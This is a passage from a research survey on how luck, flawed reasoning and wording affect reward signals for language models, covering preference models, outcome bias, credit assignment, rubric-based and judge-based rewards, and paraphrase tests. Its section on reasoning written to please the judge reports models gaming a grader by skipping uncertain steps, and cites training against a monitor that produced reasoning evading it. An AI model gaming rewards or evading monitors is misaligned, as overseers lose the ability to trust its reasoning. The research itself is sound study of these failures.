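Reliance on particular words explains much of the pattern, including the drop to 51.5% on a second set of mathematics responses. It doesn't explain why implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. Explicit models also rely on wording to some extent, since they lost almost nine points when the chat responses were reworded.

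Some researchers had suggested that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through every point of a graph and back to the start. The implicit models ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly without ever producing a valid route, so they did not need to learn to write good answers in order to recognize them.

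### A good decision or a good result?

Luck can also affect the comparisons themselves when people judge behaviour whose result partly depended on chance. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two accounts of what people express when they choose between short clips of behaviour.

The standard account is that people compare returns, the total reward collected in each clip. The alternative is that they compare regret, which measures how much each action gave up relative to the best one available:

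regret = sum over actions of (expected total after the best action − expected total after the chosen action)

Both accounts use the Bradley-Terry formula, one with the return as the score and the other with the negative of the regret. Because regret is calculated from expected totals, it does not depend on whether a gamble succeeded by luck.

In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and have an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. Accepting is worthwhile if the win is 11, but not if it is 9.

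| | A win pays 11 | A win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of betting | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Ranking by return | Won bet, declined bet, lost bet | Won bet, declined bet, lost bet |
| Ranking by regret | Won and lost bets tied, then declined bet | Declined bet, then won and lost bets tied |

Someone who always prefers the higher return makes the same choices whether or not the bet is worth taking, so even unlimited comparisons could not reveal whether it is. Real choices are less consistent, so how often people choose the won bet would carry some information about its size. Rankings by regret show directly which decision was better.

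To find out which account fits people better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who compared clips of a delivery van in a simple game. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, versus 0.62 for return and 0.69 for random guessing. This shows that people consider where a clip leaves the van as well as the reward collected during the clip. It doesn't show whether they discount luck, because nothing in the game was random. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions.

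### Outcome bias

Psychology experiments have found that people often fail to account for luck when they judge decisions. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students evaluated decisions after learning their outcomes. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, including the probabilities, so they could learn nothing about the quality of a decision from its outcome.

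In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and lower 9% of the time. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this experiment online with 692 people and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

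In another of the original experiments, a man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

Most students who were asked said that outcomes should not count. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey still found the bias when they analysed only the ratings of people who said this.

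The fifth experiment asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose card decks for them. A red card won money and a black one did not. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition, the other student drew first from the deck with the unknown mix and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the first deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. Participants nevertheless rewarded the worse decision. When the other student won both times, 13 participants became more willing to let them choose and one became less willing. When the other student lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

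Baron and Hershey note that a good outcome is fair evidence of a good decision when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not. Outcome bias is giving the outcome extra weight when the judge already has the relevant information. People who compare language-model responses may well show this bias if they know the right answer while judging the reasoning. A reward model trained on the assumption that their choices measure regret would then include their bias in the reward.

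### Copying lucky gambles

Some methods learn a policy from recorded behaviour without first learning a reward model. A return-conditioned policy, such as Decision Transformer, learns to predict the next action in episodes that ended with a given return. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high return, and the policy imitates the agents in high-return episodes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why this fails when chance affects the results.

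Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 5 a quarter of the time and loses 3 otherwise. The gamble loses 1 on average. A record of 1,000 episodes, half of them gambles, would look like this:

| Action | Return | Episodes | Average return for this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +1 | 500 | +1 |
| Gamble, won | +5 | 125 | −1 |
| Gamble, lost | −3 | 375 | −1 |

Every episode with a return of 5 is a winning gamble, so a policy asked for 5 will always gamble and lose 1 on average. More data won't help, because the policy will still learn how to get 5 only from the wins.

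Asking for a modest return doesn't always solve the problem either. In Paster and colleagues' version, one of the gambles sometimes yields the same reward as the safe action. A policy asked for that reward gambles a third of the time and gets an average reward of −0.17, although the safe action always yields the requested reward.

They prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target reveals nothing about how the environment will respond to its actions. A return of 5 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble will win. The average return for an action passes because it is the same whether the gamble wins or loses. In the example, if every gamble were labelled −1 and every safe action +1, a policy asked for +1 would choose the safe action.

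The ESPER method extends this to longer episodes, in which exact sequences of actions rarely repeat. One network sorts episodes into groups that reflect how the agent behaved. A second network predicts the environment's next state, and training penalizes any grouping that improves its predictions, since such a grouping must contain information about luck. ESPER then gives each episode the average return of its group and trains the policy on those averages.

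In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games and the ordinary return-conditioned policy won 57%. Training the ordinary policy on all 5 million recorded steps instead of 5% of them did not improve it. ESPER depends on a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and Paster and colleagues warn that its grouping of trajectories may fail without one.

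Fine-tuning a language model only on its correct responses has a milder form of the same problem. Filtering raises the share of responses from methods that succeed more often, so in the earlier policy-gradient example it cuts the flawed share from 70% to 39%. But the model is still trained to imitate the flawed responses that remain, and the filter has removed the failures that would have counted against their methods.

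### Subtracting the luck afterwards

Counterfactual credit assignment keeps the failures and tries to remove luck from the advantage. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with Alice, who plays football badly but wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Ordinary policy-gradient training would reinforce everything Alice did, because it compares the win with a baseline, the result expected before anyone knew how good Megan was.

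Mesnard and colleagues add information from later in the episode to the baseline. This changes the advantage from G − V(X) to G − V(X, Φ), where G is the return, X is the situation before the action, Φ is the later information, and V is the expected return given the variables in brackets.

For example, suppose good play by Alice adds 1 point and a strong teammate adds 10, and each has a 50% chance of being present. The expected return is 5.5 at first, 10.5 once we know the teammate is strong, and 0.5 once we know the teammate is weak.

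| Alice's play | Teammate | Return | Ordinary advantage | Advantage with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Strong | 11 | +5.5 | +0.5 |
| Bad | Strong | 10 | +4.5 | −0.5 |
| Good | Weak | 1 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
| Bad | Weak | 0 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

Good play averages +0.5 and bad play −0.5 under both methods. The ordinary method needs many games to reach those averages, while the hindsight method gives Alice's play the right sign in every game.

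The later information, Φ, must be independent of the action being credited, given the situation at the time. If Φ revealed how Alice had played, the baseline would rise and fall with her play, and the advantage would be close to zero whatever she did. Mesnard and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, the policy update is still correct on average and the advantage varies no more than before.

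The algorithm learns Φ from the whole episode. Training rewards Φ for predicting the return and penalizes it if another network can use it to identify the action. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key early on to open a door for a small reward at the end. In between, apples of randomly varying value accounted for most of the total reward. Ordinary training needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned the task much faster. On a simpler task with almost no randomness, the new method did worse than ordinary training because Φ still contained some information about the action, so the algorithm attributed part of the agent's success to chance.

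### Luck that comes from the model

Regret, ESPER and counterfactual credit assignment all deal with luck in the environment, where the same action can lead to different results. When a language model answers a fixed question and the grader is reliable, the same response always earns the same reward, so the luck comes from the model itself. To correct for this kind of luck, each method would need information that ordinary language-model training doesn't provide.

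"Sweden" is the best possible answer to the question about Astrid Lindgren's birthplace, so it has zero regret even if the model guessed. Penalizing the guess would require a record of what the model knew and comparing the guess with the best decision given that knowledge, which might have been to abstain.

To apply ESPER's averages, a trainer would need to know which method produced each response. The trainer could then group responses to many questions by method, such as recall or guessing from names, and reward each response with its group's average success. But the written response often doesn't reveal the method. Even with perfect groups, responses produced by a shortcut that works 95% of the time would receive nearly full reward.

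Counterfactual credit assignment requires later information that is independent of the step being credited. In a chain of reasoning, the luck after a step comes mostly from what the model writes next, which depends on that step. For instance, whether a second mistake cancels the first depends on what the first mistake was. Zhang's example of an action that always matches a hidden coin toss also violates this condition, because the result of the toss reveals the action.

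The methods are better suited to agents that use outside tools. If a website goes down at random during a task, a log can record the failure and the baseline can account for it. The trainer would still have to check that the agent's own requests had not brought the site down.

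## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

When a language model answers a fixed question, the written response is often the only evidence of how it reached the answer. A judge, usually another language model, can read the response and withhold credit if the argument doesn't support the answer. How much this helps depends on how many correct answers have flawed reasoning and how reliably judges catch the flaws.

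### Six kinds of flawed positive

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined 680 responses that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave to 170 competition-style mathematics questions. They had trained the model by rewarding it only for correct answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of ways in which bad reasoning had led to right answers. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked the responses and revised the list into six kinds of flaw.

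| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero, but the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | After some confused steps, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
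| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The coincidences that lead from flawed reasoning to a correct answer can be quite elaborate. Mang and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator. The correct probability is 7/22. The model got 9/20, but its final answer was still correct because both fractions give a sum of 29.

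The researchers tested their automatic judge against labels in which annotators had marked 152 of this model's 403 correct answers (38%) as flawed.

### Jumping to an answer the model already has

In a miracle step, the right answer appears without anything before it that could have produced it. To find out whether the model could already produce the answer without working, Mang and colleagues had it give only a final answer, and collected its 64 most probable answers to each question. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the test. It was among them for 83% of questions with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flawed positives.

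On the AIME, 64 different numbers picked at random from 0 to 999 would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The model therefore had some access to the answers without reasoning in writing. Mang and colleagues think it had memorised some of them, although they call the link only correlational in the latest version of their paper. Some of the lists look more like estimation than memory. For a question whose answer is 809, the model's candidates also included 807, 808 and 810.

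The difference between 83% and 63% is also less certain than it looks. If the comparison used the 21 miracle steps in the table, 20 percentage points is about four of them.

### Invalid reasoning or missing rigour?

In 2025, the same researchers tested four leading models on 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers chose questions that are easy to get right by bad reasoning, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. All four models are also now old.

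Many of the flaws were gaps in rigour. On one question, two models noticed that a pattern seemed to repeat and relied on it without proof. On another, GPT-5 ignored the possibility that a denominator was zero. A strict examiner would deduct marks for both, but a model that skips a proof may still have found the answer by a sound method. In the table above, neglected preconditions, overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases, and in most of these the unproved claim was true.

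A 2026 study that left out such gaps found far less luck. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted a step as an error only if it made a false claim, not if it merely omitted a proof. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error (16%). They sorted these errors by the part each one played:

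- Eight occurred in an attempt that the model abandoned or corrected.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were slips in calculation that could not change the requested answer.
- Two undermined the argument for the answer.

Only the last two solutions, about 1% of the correct ones, were lucky in the sense used here. In one, the model had to say which property of a violin changes when a mute is placed on the bridge, and in which direction. It answered "down" because the amplitude of a resonance falls. The question was about the resonance's frequency, which also falls. In the other, the model had to count the values below 14 in a series. It wrongly treated two of them as identical, but the count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

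The two studies used different subjects, models and definitions, so the fall from 38% to 16% or 1% does not measure progress. Yeadon and colleagues also chose questions that are hard to guess, with exact answers and several steps of reasoning. Their results show that a flawed positive need not be lucky. If a model makes a slip in a side remark, its correct answer may still come from the competence it appears to show.

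Even experts find these errors hard to locate. Physicists and a panel of language models independently labelled most of the solutions. They agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but when both found one, they picked the same step as the first error only 51% of the time. The lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed positives.

### Rewarding the whole solution

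To discourage flawed positives, Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for a correct answer with a score for the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, listing what any valid solution must do, such as checking that a divisor is not zero. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce those scores. This rubric reward model supplied the reward for training a Qwen3 model on about 9,000 problems.

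They compared the result with the model trained only on correct answers. Their main measure was Verified Pass@1024, which works like CoT-Pass@K with Gemini as the judge. On AIME 2024, it rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The score based on answers alone also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the improvement does not depend entirely on how Gemini grades the reasoning.

Rubric training also changed which flaws appeared in correct answers.

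| Kind of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Irrelevant error | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Irrelevant errors increased, probably because the model wrote longer solutions, which left more room for small slips. However, these counts exclude every response that got a perfect rubric score from Gemini, so they omit the flaws that this kind of grading misses. The overall improvement appears smaller in the human labels. Annotators found flaws in 33% of the rubric-trained model's correct answers (153 of 457), compared with 38% for the other model.

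It is also unclear how much of the gain came from withholding credit for lucky answers. Unlike the ordinary reward, the rubric gives partial credit for good work that ends in a wrong answer. The rubric also passes on some of Gemini's knowledge of how to solve each problem. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the benefit of using rubrics from that of having such a strong teacher.

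### A middle reward for flawed positives

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers, but gave a smaller reward when the reasoning was flawed. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they first found that 20% to 40% of correct rollouts from three models were flawed. The share was highest on questions that a model rarely answered correctly, as the formula for the lucky share would predict. Under ordinary training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed near 30%.

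Ding and colleagues then tried treating flawed positives as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first than with ordinary training, but did better in the end. They conclude that flawed positives help the model early in training, when it produces few sound solutions, but hold it back later.

Their method, FAPO, therefore rewards a sound rollout with +1, a flawed positive with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Since GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, the effect of the 0 changes as the model improves. If a group has more wrong rollouts than sound ones, its average is below 0, and flawed positives get a positive advantage. Once sound rollouts outnumber wrong ones, that advantage becomes negative. The table shows two groups of eight rollouts.

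| Group | Method | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | Ordinary GRPO | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | FAPO | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | Ordinary GRPO | +0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | FAPO | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

The middle reward makes no difference when a group contains no sound rollout. One flawed positive alongside seven wrong answers still gets an advantage of +2.65, as in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction in reward. FAPO therefore does not protect against a lone lucky success on a very hard question.

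FAPO improved the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on all six tests that the researchers report in detail. The gains ranged from 1.8 points on MATH to 6.6 on AMC, and the gain on the programming test LiveCodeBench was 5.0. On the other three tests, the researchers also measured how many correct answers had flawed reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary | Flawed share, FAPO |
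|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions, which are much easier to guess than a three-digit number. FAPO barely reduced its flawed share.

Qwen3-32B judged the answers behind these figures, and it had also labelled the training data for FAPO's own judge. As a check, people read 20 correct answers from each model on each test. The number of flawed answers fell from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025 and from 10 to 7 on GPQA-Diamond. These results are in the same direction, but the samples are too small to confirm the size of the effect.

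FAPO may also start penalizing flawed positives too late. In a comparison using the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 32.1 and FAPO scored 36.8. A version that started sooner, when sound rollouts were only half as common as wrong ones, scored 39.6.

### How accurate are the judges?

Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 correct answers from their two models.

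| Annotators' verdict | Gemini approves | Gemini objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 462 | 93 |
| Flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 17% of the sound ones, so about a quarter of the solutions it flagged were sound. The 98.1% precision reported in the paper applies to the solutions Gemini passed, not to those it flagged. Gemini flagged sound solutions from both models at about the same rate, so a bias towards the rubric-trained model's answers probably doesn't explain the gains.

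Running a large judge on every rollout takes a lot of compute, and smaller judges tend to be overcritical. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found 97.9% of flawed positives, but only 69.4% of its objections were right. Small judges often objected to trivial things, such as an unsimplified fraction. The researchers trained the model with rewards for both reaching the right verdict and naming a step close to the actual error, since a judge that gives only a yes-or-no verdict can also be right by luck. After training, it found 91.4% of flawed positives, and 87.5% of its objections were right.

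In *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, process reward models, which score a solution step by step, missed more errors than general language models used as judges, but raised fewer false alarms.

Judges do much worse on some kinds of flaw. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems without changing the answers. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Recent leading models gave full marks to between 17% and 48% of the damaged solutions, even though they could solve nearly all the problems themselves. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, detected the damage 83.4% of the time.

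In a separate experiment, 195 people noticed it 74.5% of the time, though the problems were easier. They were close to chance when a step was missing, which was also the hardest case for the models. Part of the difficulty is again that an incomplete solution is not clearly invalid. Gemini may have done much better in Mang and colleagues' study because of the kinds of flaw involved and because its instructions listed them in detail.

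These differences greatly affect how many lucky solutions still get rewarded. In the earlier policy-gradient example, 39% of rewarded rollouts were flawed. A judge that approves 83% of sound solutions and 3% of flawed ones, like Gemini in the table above, would reduce that share to about 2%. A judge that approves 90% of sound solutions and 48% of flawed ones would reduce it only to 26%.

### The correct answer sways the judge

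A judge that solves the problem itself may approve a solution because its final answer matches the judge's own. Sun and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models. They took damaged solutions that the models had wrongly approved and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The verdict changed in 50% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, so the correct answer had helped the flawed reasoning pass.

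Telling the judge the right answer does not solve this problem. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics solutions, both with and without access to the right answer. With access, the judges detected errors in solutions with wrong answers 30 percentage points more often. For flawed positives, detection fell from about 52% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge can detect an error by comparing answers only when the answers differ.

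The researchers then told seven of the judges that a solution's wrong answer was the correct one. The judges objected 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a judge had previously found the exact step where the solution first went wrong, without being shown any answer. In 98 of these, the judge now approved the solution. When the judges were instead given a false answer that conflicted with a sound solution, they objected 58 percentage points more often, and 83% of these new objections blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

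This matters for training because Mang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues gave their judges the right answer when looking for flawed positives. Every candidate solution already matches that answer, so providing it can't expose the flaw and may encourage approval. It would be easy to withhold the answer and compare the results. Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found a faulty reference answer in 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely.

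### Reasoning written to please the judge

A judge that is accurate on existing solutions may become less accurate once a model trains against it, for the same reason that a grader with few errors can still reward the word "python". Ding and colleagues saw this when they rewarded the share of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to skip steps it was unsure about, which produced jumps in reasoning, one of the habits they wanted to remove. The model's accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

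Rubrics are harder to satisfy this way because they list required steps, but it can still happen. In Mang and colleagues' tests, 17.6% of the solutions that had correct answers and a perfect score from the rubric reward model were flawed. The reward model also stayed fixed during training, so it could not adapt to new ways of earning a high score. Some solutions became longer, but longer ones were slightly less likely to pass Gemini's check, which suggests that the model was not passing simply by writing more.

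Yeadon and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded it. To detect this, developers would need to have people, or a judge not used in training, read samples throughout the run.

### Checking proofs and facts

Plausible writing alone is much less likely to pass a formal proof checker. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated premises. Each problem gives some premises and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In three separate lines of reasoning, the model tries to prove the statement, tries to prove its opposite, and considers whether the premises are insufficient. Lean checks the two proofs.

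The whole response gets a reward based on its final answer, as in GRPO. Each line of reasoning also gets its own reward, and the resulting advantage applies only to the tokens in that line. Even when the final answer is right, an invalid proof can therefore get less credit than the rest of the response. The table shows average accuracy on six logic tests for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
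|---|---|
| Problems in ordinary language, no extra training | 80.70% |
| Problems translated into Lean, no extra training | 90.00% |
| Translated, trained with random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translated, trained with one reward per response | 92.70% |
| Translated, trained with separate credit for each line | 93.67% |
| Same, but with credit for the two proofs swapped | 72.75% |
| Separate credit, plus repairing failed proofs at test time | 96.53% |

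Translating the problems made the largest difference. Separate credit added only 0.97 points, and ordinary rewards were only 0.76 points better than random ones. Assigning credit to the wrong place hurt accuracy much more than assigning it correctly helped. Applying each line's credit to the entire response lowered accuracy to 90.76%, below the result without separate credit.

Lean also can't check whether the translation from English is faithful. If a premise changes meaning in translation, a valid proof may support the wrong conclusion. Most reasoning outside mathematics and logic has no formal version to check.

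For factual questions, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, divided the reasoning into atomic facts, short claims that a checker can compare separately with evidence such as Wikipedia passages. The checker gives each fact a score r from −1 (unsupported or contradicted) to +1 (supported). Because checkers make mistakes, FARCA then removes the most relevant sentence of evidence and checks the fact again. If the score changes a lot, the original verdict probably depended on the evidence, so it gets a weight w closer to 1. With A for the rollout's ordinary advantage, the tokens that state the fact get

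new advantage = (1 − w) × A + w × r × |A|

Suppose a rollout has an advantage of +1.2 because its answer is correct, but one fact scores −0.8. With a weight of 0.7, the tokens for that fact get 0.36 − 0.67 = −0.31, so training discourages the false claim while still reinforcing other parts of the response. With a weight of 0.2, they would get +0.77.

Invented claims may escape this penalty. If the evidence doesn't mention a claim, removing a sentence changes nothing, and FARCA's settings give a weight of about 0.31. Even with the lowest possible score of −1, the claim in a correct rollout keeps 38% of the ordinary positive advantage. The false claim lowers the reward for the whole rollout, but its tokens can still be reinforced because the answer happened to be correct.

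Xie and colleagues tested FARCA on two 3-billion-parameter models. The Qwen model trained with FARCA answered 45.4% of questions truthfully on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 42.6% when trained with GRPO on the same data. The average score on four tests of factual accuracy was 25.4 with FARCA and 23.2 with GRPO. Spreading the credit for each fact over its whole sentence lowered FARCA's average to 24.4, and so did trusting every verdict fully. The gains are modest, and both models are small and still answered most of the questions badly.

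### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

A judge, a proof checker and a fact checker all examine what the model wrote. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a written rationale may not reflect the model's actual computation, even if it can be checked. The direct-answer test makes this a practical concern, because a model that can produce the right answer without any working may also write a valid derivation to fit an answer it has already recalled.

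Someone who needs a proof can use that derivation, since its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. How the model found it matters more to a researcher who wants to know which parts of the network solve the problem. Selecting only responses with sound written reasoning would remove most miracle steps from the data, but the remaining answers could still come from memory. Causal tracing might then locate that recall instead of the calculation on the page.

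## Paraphrased inputs as a test and as training data

In a paraphrase test, a researcher rewords a question without changing its meaning and checks whether the model still answers correctly. For example, "Astrid Lindgren was born in" might become "Astrid Lindgren is originally from". The test needs only the model's answers, so it works even when the written reasoning is missing or misleading. A model that was right once by guessing randomly will probably be wrong on some rewordings, but a model that guesses from her name will be right on all of them.

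### What three wordings filter out

Suppose a model answers four-option questions in three ways. In 40% of cases it is competent and always right. In 10% it follows a shortcut that always happens to be right. In the other 50% it guesses at random. When tested on one wording of each question, it is right in 40 + 10 + 12.5 = 62.5% of cases, and 22.5/62.5, or 36%, of its correct answers are unsound because they come from the shortcut or from guessing.

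If a question counts only when the model answers three different wordings correctly, random guessing passes with a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, and the unsound share falls to 21%. Shortcuts account for 93% of the remaining unsound cases, and adding more wordings cannot reduce the unsound share below 20%.

The figure of 1 in 64 holds only if guesses on different wordings are independent. If the model makes one guess and repeats it for every wording, the test filters out no lucky guesses.

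| Test | Competent | Shortcut | Guesses | Unsound share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 40% | 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| Three wordings, independent guesses | 40% | 10% | 0.8% | 21% |
| Three wordings, model repeats half its guesses | 40% | 10% | 6.6% | 29% |
| Three wordings, model repeats every guess | 40% | 10% | 12.5% | 36% |

### ParaRel and the limits of agreement

PRISM, the method for separating recall from guesses and shortcuts, takes its wordings from ParaRel, a collection that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. ParaRel has 328 wordings for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its original network. The researchers gave BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, sentences such as "Homeland premiered on ____" and "Homeland originally aired on ____".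 The models could choose only from the answers that occur for that relation.

BERT-large answered correctly for 48.1% of facts with the standard wording, but for only 29.5% with every wording. Of the facts it seemed to know when tested only with the standard wording, it therefore got about 39% wrong with at least one other wording.

The results also cast doubt on the independence assumption. For facts that BERT-large got wrong under every wording, pairs of wordings produced the same wrong answer 48.1% of the time. Independent guesses from a long list of networks or cities would agree much less often, although some of these answers may have been false beliefs rather than guesses.

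For comparison, Elazar and colleagues included a rule that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It was right on 23.1% of facts, and its score was the same when a fact counted only if the answer was right for every wording. On this stricter measure, the rule beat the language model RoBERTa-large, which scored 22.5%.

PRISM's shortcut examples show the same limit. Saynova and colleagues selected them for consistency across wordings, so all 8,352 examples for GPT-2 XL passed a paraphrase test even though their subjects are invented.

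A model can pass a paraphrase test by ignoring the words. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Rewording the instruction lowered success only on sets of tasks where the policy needed the instruction to succeed. Where the scene largely showed what the task was, stability under rewording was weak evidence that the policy had understood the instruction.

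### How often newer models change their answers

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions about facts and mathematics. They turned off random sampling so that differences in the answers would come from the wording. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
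|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On TruthfulQA, a small Qwen3 model's most common result across wordings differed from its result on the original wording for 23% of questions, but accuracy was the same either way.

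Some of these conflicts don't involve a correct answer, because on the factual tests Faghih and colleagues also counted switches between a wrong answer and no answer. The same Qwen3 model had conflicting results on 47% of SimpleQA questions but was right only about 1% of the time, so most of its conflicts must be of this kind and have nothing to do with luck.

Other studies find larger accuracy losses on multiple-choice questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded almost 53,000 questions five times each and tested 34 models. Scores fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026),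 four systems that answer questions about pathology images showed no measurable accuracy loss but changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

The wording of a goal also affects graders' scores. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that scored robot videos from 1 to 5 for progress towards a written goal. A contradiction meant that the same video got a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another. When the rewordings switched between describing an action and describing its result, GPT-5.1 produced contradictions for 30.0% of videos and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 16.4%.

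Stable scores were not always accurate. With simple synonym changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had contradictions on 5.1% of videos and Gemini 3 Flash on 27.1%, but Claude's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 1.00 points, compared with 0.68 for Gemini's.

These models are all weaker than today's leading systems, so current rates may be lower, but the evidence on scale is mixed. Larger Qwen3 models answered questions more consistently in Faghih and colleagues' tests, while larger models in two families tended to be less consistent as robot graders.

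### What a strict test discards

The worked example assumed that a competent model is right under every wording. Suppose instead that it has a 90% chance of being right on each wording, independent of the others. The shortcut still always works, and the guesses are independent.

| Wordings the model must get right | Competent cases that pass | Unsound share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 38% |
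| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 35% | 42% |

Requiring correct outputs on ten wordings of a prompt gives a worse selection than requiring one, because cases where the model recalls the answer keep dropping out while those where it uses a shortcut remain. A stricter threshold therefore doesn't necessarily give interpretability researchers cleaner examples of recall.

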